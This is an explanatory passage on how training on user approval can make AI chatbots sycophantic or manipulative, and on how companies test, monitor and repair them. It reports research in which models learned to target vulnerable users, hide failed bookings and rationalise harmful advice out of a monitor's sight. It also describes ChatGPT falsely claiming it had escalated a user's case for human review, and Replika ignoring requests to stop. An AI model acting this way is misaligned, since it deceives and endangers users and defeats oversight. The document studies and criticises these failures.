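Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. The first sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its comments on an argument, poem or maths solution become more positive when the user says she likes the work. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences and software scores how offensive the results are. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when every user was gameable.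 When 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's.

These tests contained none of the notes or situations that set off the harmful replies. Also, the toxicity test checks for offensive language, which a cheerful message telling someone to keep gambling may not contain. But the bad behaviour carried over to new topics in the same setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings.

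An AI judge that read conversations like those used in training caught blatant encouragement in therapy talk and political questions. It was less reliable at spotting subtle steering in the other two settings. Outside testers would also struggle to run this check because they don't have the company's training conversations.

Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't be a dependable safeguard either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before answering a fictional man tempted to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts. When the notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned how to help him avoid a relapse.

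The model almost always presented its harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor searching for openly malicious plans would have found few. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They used a deliberately extreme prompt to get the model's detailed reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. These examples are therefore better evidence about monitoring than about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

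### Two remedies with mixed results

As one remedy, Williams and colleagues continued safety training while the assistant learned from users, mixing in examples from HH-RLHF and another safety dataset. These examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did make the models look safer on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

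The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions: a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

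In booking help, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed this even though its input included the failed booking attempts and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. This may be worse for users, because someone who has been talked out of a trip may never learn that the real reason was a software error, while someone with a false confirmation will probably find out at the airport.

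In therapy talk and political questions, filtering failed in a different way. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it left in. If users prefer more encouragement, the highest-rated conversations left after filtering will tend to be those just short of the judge's limit. Training on them pushes the model towards more encouragement, which can take it past that limit.

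*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites later attempts to reduce deception by adding a specific measure of it to the reward, or by training models to monitor themselves. A developer would need to test these methods in a setting like the booking one, where blocking an obvious lie led to subtler steering.

### How much the simulation can prove

The users who rated the assistant were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and real people who neglect their medication don't reliably feel better. The researchers say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that the simulated feedback only needs to resemble that of a few real users, because manipulation emerged even when only 2% of the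 simulated users gave feedback that could be gamed.

Real people have the weaknesses that Williams and colleagues simulated. Many like having their views confirmed, rate advice before its consequences appear, or can't see what a program has done. When a model helps with bookings, even sensible users would be misled, because none of them can see the error. The researchers also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

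This is good evidence that training on approval *can* produce targeted manipulation, but much weaker evidence of how likely that is in a real product. The simulation supplied a rating for every conversation, and the main experiments used no other reward. Meta's assistant, by contrast, received hearts on very few replies, and those hearts were only a minor part of its reward. Llama also usually played both assistant and user, so the assistant may have learned to exploit Llama's quirks as a rater rather than human weaknesses.

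The experiment could also understate the danger. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training over one or two turns. A companion that talks to someone for months has many more chances to influence them.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the same researchers ran the Gemma check, so it is not an independent replication on current systems. However, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* lists their work among several studies in which training on feedback, bad examples or biased users led to manipulation or wider dishonesty. Newer models may have safety training that is harder to undo, but they may also be better at inferring who is easy to influence, so the results could change in either direction.

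### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a conversation as disempowering if it moves the user towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't truly their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so the researchers mainly used AI classifiers to find conversations with the potential to cause it. Over 95% of the classifiers' severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

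| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so it isn't a subset of the column before it. It probably misses some cases, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

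These rates are low, but at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A companion app, where most conversations are personal, could have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

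In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users usually asked for the confirmation or the script, and seldom objected to what they received. The transcripts generally show people handing over their judgement rather than an assistant persuading reluctant users.

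In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback, ratings depended on what had gone wrong. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values got a much lower share. This contrast is partly built into the method, because the researchers often identified such actions by the user's expressions of regret. But it also shows a limit of feedback in any two-way loop, because users who can mark down advice they regret are still unlikely to mark down a conversation that gave them a false belief they still hold.

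A company's reward model can score replies differently from how its users rate them. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts, designed to elicit disempowering replies, to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies neither substantially increased nor decreased the share of disempowering ones, so it was less worrying than the raw votes but offered little protection. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the AI grader sometimes classified similar replies differently.

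The study also found at least 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, about 2% of the total. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable. This could reflect targeting like that in the simulation, or people in a crisis may simply be more likely to ask what to believe or do. Williams and colleagues compared replies to identical requests from vulnerable and stable simulated users, but the researchers in this study didn't make that comparison with Claude's replies to real users.

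Among conversations with feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and rose sharply around June. The sharp rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or grown more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any model or training method.

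Williams and colleagues write that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very dangerous happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They see this as a possible link between such training and harm. On one of these platforms, run by Chai Research, a chatbot sent a man who later killed himself messages like those from the model the researchers had trained. These cases justify an investigation, but they can't show that feedback training caused the messages. Companion apps may also attract more people already in distress.

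In the simulation, training on approval caused a model to single out gameable users, but those users were invented. In the Claude study, real people approved of conversations that may have harmed them, but the study does not show that training on approval made those conversations more common. Neither study shows that a deployed tutor or companion has learned to target its most easily influenced users. A company could test for this by training two versions of its model, one with users' votes and one without, and comparing their replies to the same requests from vulnerable and less vulnerable people.

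## Testing an update before and after release

A company can check an updated tutor or companion in several ways, including comparing two versions' replies to the same requests. OpenAI describes its checks in its account of the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. Before a release, it runs offline tests, has experts talk to the model, tests its safety, and tries it on a small number of users. After the release, it monitors the model and can restore the previous version.

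### What each check can and can't catch

An offline test scores a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, without involving users. OpenAI's offline tests cover maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. A company can repeat them on every version, so they are good at detecting when a model has lost a known skill, such as expanding brackets. But they cover only the faults somebody thought to look for. A test made of single prompts would also miss a tutor that gives a good first hint and then hands over the answer as soon as the student complains.

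Expert testers can adapt as a conversation develops, so they may notice a fault that nobody has written a test for, such as a companion whose sympathy has become overly sentimental. At OpenAI, these testers are experienced model designers who know the company's written rules of behaviour, and the company informally calls their sessions "vibe checks". However, an employee who talks to a companion for an afternoon probably isn't lonely, hasn't been talking to it for a year, and won't rely on its advice to decide whether to leave her husband.

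In early 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users. The company also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. For its most powerful models and riskiest new products, it also used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company tried to provoke harmful behaviour. These tests work best when the model should refuse a request or handle an obvious danger. The man who wants his companion to say he treated his friend fairly isn't asking for anything forbidden, so a sycophantic reply to him could easily pass.

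A small A/B test is the first check that involves ordinary users. It can show that they dislike a change the company's staff liked. OpenAI judges these tests by ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, none of which identifies a reply that people enjoy and later regret.

A company can then release the update in steps, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits how many people a fault can affect before somebody notices it. The company can monitor complaints, ratings and samples of conversations to find problems in uses that no tester imagined, but by then some users have already had bad replies. Monitoring also depends partly on users recognising that something is wrong.

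Rolling back an update restores the old model but doesn't undo everything the new one changed. A user who sent an angry message on the new model's advice can't unsend it. The product's memory may still hold notes from those conversations, and the company may later train on the logs. The company should therefore mark the affected period in its data and keep those conversations out of training until someone has reviewed them.

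### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. To make an update, it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined the added reward based on users' ratings with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

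The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had research projects on emotional reliance and mirroring, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

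The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began the full rollback the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

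In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. This is plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment that would confirm it, such as retraining the model without the ratings. It's also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down in its first statement as signals it already used to teach its models, but presented them in its later account as an addition.

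The example of the man who cancelled on his friend shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. The candid reply led by 0.2 on the main reward, and a model trained with β at 0.1 gave it 88% of the time. Suppose one change cuts that lead by 0.12 and another cuts it by 0.1. The trained model then gives the candid reply 69% of the time with only the first change and 73% with only the second. With both, the agreeable reply leads by 0.02, and the model gives the candid reply only 45% of the time. A company that required at least two-thirds candid replies would approve either change alone but reject the two together. It has to test the finished model and, if it fails, remove the changes one at a time to find the cause.

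A larger A/B test of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the expert testers' judgment. That seems right, although it's easier to say now that we know the testers had noticed a real problem. Testers must sometimes feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

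OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, the company had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

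The first promise matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. But it leaves the company to judge when its testers' unease is serious enough to act on. A stricter rule would delay the release if two testers independently report the same problem, until somebody has built a test for it. Volunteers are also an imperfect remedy, since people who sign up to try an early model may be more enthusiastic about it than most users.

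### What a sycophancy test needs

OpenAI describes the safety testing for its major launches in public documents called system cards. A sycophancy score in a system card is hard to interpret unless the company explains what the test contained. If the user is wrong in every prompt, a model that contradicts everybody will get a perfect score. A fair test has equal numbers of prompts in which the user is right and wrong, with a separate score for each group.

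The test should also resemble real use. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models more sycophantic, so a test on empty accounts may be a poor guide to how a companion that remembers its users will behave. For a tutor, some test conversations should include a student who insists on a wrong answer for several turns. For a companion, some should include users who seem isolated or dependent, since the standard tests that Williams and colleagues used didn't detect a model that had learned to harm only such users.

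The company also needs a grader that was not used in training. If developers train the model to improve its sycophancy score, that score could become misleading, as the reward model's scores did for version 12 of Meta's companion model. Using new prompts for each release and having people do some of the grading would reduce this risk.

### When harm falls on a small group

Suppose a companion gives harmful replies to 5% of its users during a test. An update leaves that figure unchanged for most people but raises it to 45% for the 2% who are vulnerable, much as the simulated model learned to single out gameable users. The overall rate becomes

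0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 45% = 5.8%

The rise is only 0.8 percentage points. With 10,000 people on each version, about 500 would get harmful replies from the old one and 580 from the new one. A standard statistical test would detect this difference about seven times in ten. Even if it did, a manager who saw that approval had risen by 5% might decide that the extra harm was acceptable. On a service with 500 million users, four million more people would receive harmful replies.

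Each group of 10,000 contains only about 200 vulnerable people. But if the company analyses these people separately, it will find that about 10 received harmful replies from the old version and about 90 from the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed on each version, where a is the old rate and b is the new one:

people needed ≈ 7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (b − a)²

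With 7.85 in the formula, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a change half as large requires a test roughly four times the size. The table applies the formula to three possible updates. The last column is rounded up because the formula underestimates the size needed when groups are small.

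| Harm among vulnerable users rises from 5% to | Overall rise | People per version, if everyone is analysed together | People per version, if vulnerable users are analysed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.8 points | 12,500 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.3 points | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 750,000 | 22,000 |

Analysing all users together makes the effect 50 times smaller, so for these three updates the test needs between about 900 and 1,700 times as many people as a test of only vulnerable users. Analysing the vulnerable 2% separately needs only 50 times as many, because the company has to recruit 50 users to find one who is vulnerable.

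To do this, the company has to know who is vulnerable. It could invite users to answer a few questions about loneliness and mood before the test, or have software look for signs of distress in earlier chats, which is more intrusive. Either method will make mistakes but can still be useful. Suppose the software finds only 100 of the 200 vulnerable people on each version and wrongly flags 100 others. Harmful replies in the flagged group would still rise from 5% to 25%. The company should flag people before the test starts. If the new version encourages people to confide more, flagging during the test would make more people on that version appear vulnerable, and the flagged groups would no longer be comparable.

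A company that examines many groups will also get false alarms. With 20 separate groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The company can require stronger evidence from each group, for instance by dividing the 5% by 20, or repeat the test on new users in any group that looks worse. The increase from 10 people to 90 in the example would easily pass even the stricter test.

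A test that finds no significant harm may have been too small to detect it. Khan Academy's rule of shipping a change only if no guardrail metric has worsened therefore depends on the test being large enough. If 5% of the 200 vulnerable people on each version received harmful replies, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4.3 to +4.3 percentage points, so the true rate among vulnerable people could have almost doubled. Narrowing that interval to one point either way would take about 3,650 vulnerable people on each version, or more than 180,000 total users per version. A company should decide in advance how large a rise it would tolerate, and hold the update back until it can rule out anything larger.

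Few companies could put that many people in a small A/B test, but a gradual release can reach that many. On a service with 500 million users, the first 1% would include 100,000 vulnerable people. At that stage, though, the harmful update in the example would have given harmful replies to 40,000 more people, compared with about 80 more in a test of 10,000. It makes sense to start with simulated conversations in which every user is vulnerable, since these endanger nobody and the effect isn't diluted by users who aren't vulnerable. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so the small A/B test and the gradual release should still follow.

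### How long a test should run

Adding more people to a test doesn't help if the harm appears after the test ends. Suppose the rate of harmful replies to vulnerable users is 5% in the first week and rises by ten percentage points a week, reaching 45% in the fifth. A seven-day test, the length Meta used for its companion characters, would measure only the 5% rate, even with a million users. Kirk and colleagues saw people's opinions of relationship-seeking models change substantially over four weeks, so a companion company should spend at least a month testing any update that affects warmth, memory or how the model says goodbye.

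Each person also has to stay on one version throughout, unlike in most of Khan Academy's tests.

The company must also follow up with people who leave. If 90 of the 200 vulnerable users received harmful replies and half of those 90 stopped using the app, 45 of the remaining 155 users would have been affected. A survey of current users would give a rate of 29%, when the true rate was 45%.

A company that can't delay an update for months can release it but keep a random 1% of users on the old version for comparison. It should require less evidence of harm to stop the update than evidence of benefit to release it. Checking the results every day increases the risk of a false alarm, but that would only delay the company, whereas its users would bear any harm it missed.

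### When users want the old model back

In April 2025, users' complaints about ChatGPT's new model matched safety concerns, but that August, users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, a model whose agreeable style was itself a concern. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, people began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

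Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also objected to losing the choice. Lai argues that this turned individual grievances into a collective protest, but the study can only show that the two occurred together. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

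On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't describe the removal as a safety decision. The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, since only paying users had regained access to the model. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be half a million people.

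The withdrawal still had consequences for safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement. If that is right, the two-way loop can protect a harmful model, even if nobody intends it to, because the model encourages attachment and the attached users give feedback that keeps it in service.

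The protests don't prove that it did happen, though. They show that some people were attached to GPT-4o, not that it had harmed them, and people also protest when a café they love closes. Someone who had built a business around the model had a good reason to complain whether or not it was sycophantic. A company needs to separate the reasons behind the complaints. It can respond to lost work with more notice, and to lost choice with more settings. Attachment alone isn't evidence that the model was good for the user, so the company needs to measure that separately.

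Withdrawing a model can also cause harm, and deserves as much planning as releasing one. OpenAI's 15 days' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o angered some users (PiunikaWeb, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that others started building their own versions. Homemade versions may lack ChatGPT's safeguards, so an abrupt withdrawal could leave the most attached users with less protection.

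The protests also changed later models. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. This may be a good compromise, because a model can be warm without agreeing with the user. But the company should run its sycophancy tests at every setting, since a model that is candid by default may not stay candid when a user turns up the warmth.

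### What EU law requires of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to control feedback loops in systems that it classes as high-risk and that continue to learn after release. Under Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence a system's future inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any loop that remains. Article 15(5) requires protection of high-risk systems against attackers, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning.

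*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so that the data no longer resembles its training data. This happens when students get used to full solutions and mark down hints. A tutor retrained every night on their votes would clearly be continuing to learn. It's less clear whether the duty covers a tutor that the company leaves unchanged for a year and then replaces with a version trained on those votes, even though the feedback loop is the same.

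The article sets no minimum test size or duration and doesn't require separate results for vulnerable groups. A developer could reasonably argue that an A/B test with a good average result was an appropriate measure, even though such a test can miss serious harm to 2% of users.

In education, the Act lists four high-risk uses:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one;
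- evaluating what students have learned, including when the results steer their learning;
- assessing what level of education someone should receive;
- detecting cheating during tests.

In the examples on the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, a learning assistant counts as high-risk if it writes end-of-unit reports that teachers use when deciding grades. A language app that people choose to use, without earning a qualification, is not high-risk. Neither is a learning companion that adapts lessons for students with dyslexia or autism, provided it isn't meant to assess them or determine grades.

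By these examples, the tutor that helps with brackets would probably fall outside the high-risk class, but would enter it if its reports counted towards the student's grade. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the Act's phrase about steering learning could describe almost any tutor that checks a student's progress and chooses the next exercise. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, state that their examples aren't exhaustive and may change. An AI companion used only for company isn't on the education list, though other parts of the Act may apply to it.

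The duties for these educational systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If a private tutoring company launches before December 2027 and keeps retraining on students' feedback, its exemption will largely depend on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

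## Turning users' reports into safety fixes

No release test catches every harmful reply, so companies also depend on people to report them. In an invented example, a woman with epilepsy tells her AI companion that she feels well and has stopped taking her tablets. The companion congratulates her on trusting her body, and she presses thumbs-up. Two days later she has a seizure. Her brother finds the conversation on her phone and reports it to the company.

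Suppose the app received 50,000 ratings that day, 92% of them positive. If the company counts the brother's report as one more thumbs-down, approval falls to 91.998%. Ratings help a company estimate how many people like something, so no single one matters much. A report of harm is evidence that something dangerous can happen, and one confirmed case is reason enough to investigate. The company should treat the brother's report as an incident and make a named person responsible for resolving it.

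### From a report to a repair

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a flaw as the behaviour or set of conditions that makes such a violation possible. Here the seizure is the incident, and the companion's tendency to praise people for stopping treatment is the flaw. Helping the woman doesn't repair the flaw, so the company has to do both.

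**Triage.** The company sorts reports by how serious the harm is, whether it is still going on and how many people it could affect. The number of complaints matters much less, so the brother's report needs attention right away even if a thousand people have complained about emojis.

Many people who come to harm never report it, so companies also use software to flag conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Software that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, about one flag in 12 would be genuine. But stricter software would miss more real cases, so a company may do better to run a second,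 more careful check on flagged conversations and have people read the most serious.

**Human review.** A trained reviewer reads the whole conversation and considers whether the woman is still in danger. The reviewer can also catch some coordinated false reports, because an invented account won't match the log.

**Diagnosis.** Engineers replay the conversation many times, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the companion praises the decision in 30 of 100 replays, but in only 2 of 100 after engineers delete the system prompt line telling it to support users' choices. That line is then the main cause, though probably not the only one.

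**Fix and new test.** The company deletes the line and adds similar conversations to the tests that every future version must pass. In some of these, a doctor told the patient to stop, to check that the companion doesn't scold everyone. Even if the companion passes 100 out of 100 replays, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, so a dangerous fault needs a larger test.

**Reply.** The company tells the brother what it found and changed. It should also search for other users who received similar advice and warn them.

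### How Khanmigo involves an adult

Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* describes moderation software that emails an adult connected to the child's account with details of any inappropriate, harmful or unsafe interaction it detects with the AI tutor. Parents and guardians can read the chat history at any time, as can teachers and school administrators where they are involved, and Khan Academy tells every child that they can.

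A parent may be able to help within minutes, but can't change the tutor. If Khanmigo gave the same bad advice to 500 children, an adult for each child might receive an email about one odd conversation. Only Khan Academy could see the pattern, so it needs to review the alerts too. Sending alerts to an adult also assumes that the adult is safe to tell. A student who knows her parents can read everything may not mention a problem at home.

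Khan Academy lets users send concerns or requests for review to its team, and it has an appeals process. Appeals matter because moderation software makes mistakes, such as flagging a history question about a massacre.

Khan Academy also limits how much each person can use the AI in a day, because it says long sessions can lead to repetitive replies or conversations that drift from education. A limit gives some protection even when the moderation software misses a problem, but it may also cut off a student revising the night before an exam.

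### Companion users who make their own repairs

Some users of AI companions try to correct harmful remarks themselves. In *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), Fan, Pei and colleagues examined 77 social media posts about discriminatory remarks by companions and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to stop them. These users deleted or rewrote replies, gave low ratings, reasoned with the companion, set a gentle example for it, got angry, edited the character's description, or stepped out of the role-play to object.

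Nine of the 20 participants gave low ratings, and one hoped this would improve the companion for other people too. Most of the other methods affect only the user's own conversations. For example, one participant found that a companion became less offensive after a long period of gentle conversation, but it made discriminatory remarks again when the participant used a new account.

These repairs can also be hard on users. Two participants argued with a companion for hours, failed to change it and came away distressed. Others hesitated to delete an offensive exchange because that would also erase happy memories from the companion. Fan and colleagues asked only how well the methods seemed to work in the short term, so their study can't show which ones actually work. They also warn that relying on users' corrections could let companies avoid their own responsibility for reducing bias. Companies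 could at least make better use of those corrections. When someone rewrites a reply to remove an insult, the app could offer to send both versions to a reviewer.

Users of Replika, a companion app made by Luka, complained for years about unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 reviews of the app from Google's app store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They excluded very short and very long reviews and selected 35,105 negative ones. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed 800.

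In 85 of the 800 reviews, users said the app's safety controls had failed. They had downvoted the advances, told the chatbot to stop, or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother", but it carried on. In 21 reviews, users said they were minors.

Users had been making these complaints since 2017. The complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, so a manager watching average ratings could easily have overlooked them. (The paper also gives December 2023 for the peak, but its data end before then.) Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023, after hostile press coverage and a ban by Italy's data protection authority on Replika's use of Italians' personal data, and complaints then fell significantly.

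The reviews can't establish how often harassment occurred, because the researchers couldn't check the conversations. But they suggest that the model wasn't the only problem. In 93 reviews, users described romantic or sexual advances followed by an offer of a paid subscription. Complaints also surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters began sending selfies, though the timing doesn't prove that the selfies caused the surge. Developers who examined only the model would miss the part that subscription offers and selfies may have played. If the product was designed to start flirting again the next day, training the chatbot to obey "stop" wouldn't help much.

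### What happened when Allan Brooks complained

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, in a conversation of more than a million words. The chatbot convinced him that he had made a powerful mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He then tried to report what had happened.

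Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now" and, hours later, told Brooks that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether other systems have flagged a conversation.

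Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological harm. After some automated messages, a personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked the team to pass his report to its safety or legal staff. The next reply explained that models make things up and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on incorrect or problematic answers. Brooks sent more detail, including files of excerpts, but still got no sign that anyone had read it properly.

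Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and that many support staff aren't equipped to deal with users in crisis. But staff don't need to resolve these cases themselves if they can recognise them and know whom to tell. Adler also recommends giving the model an accurate list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. A false promise to file a report can do more damage than a refusal, because the user may stop looking for a way to reach a person.

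Adler also tested whether software could have detected the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers they developed to study emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. Adler later ran some of these on Brooks's conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, they rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

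Adler told Fortune that the signal from OpenAI's classifiers was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but the published evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI's systems flagged Brooks's messages at the time and nobody acted. The flags came from Adler's later analysis, and Zeff reports that it's unclear whether OpenAI was running safety classifiers on ChatGPT conversations in May. A company using these classifiers as an alarm would also need to know how often they flag harmless conversations, since a chatbot may agree with everything a user says about a recipe.

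According to the New York Times report excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a flood of puzzling emails in March 2025. The writers said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A "report harm" button would have missed these early warnings, because the writers didn't think they had been harmed.

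OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress. According to Nolan, the company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. This supports limits like Khanmigo's.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced plans to introduce parental controls and to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On 3 October, the company released an updated version of GPT-5 trained to respond better to people in distress.

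OpenAI says it defined the problem, started measuring it, checked its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and product, and kept measuring. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which includes attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used the guides to teach the model and track its performance.

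| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in live use, estimated by OpenAI | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on difficult cases, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
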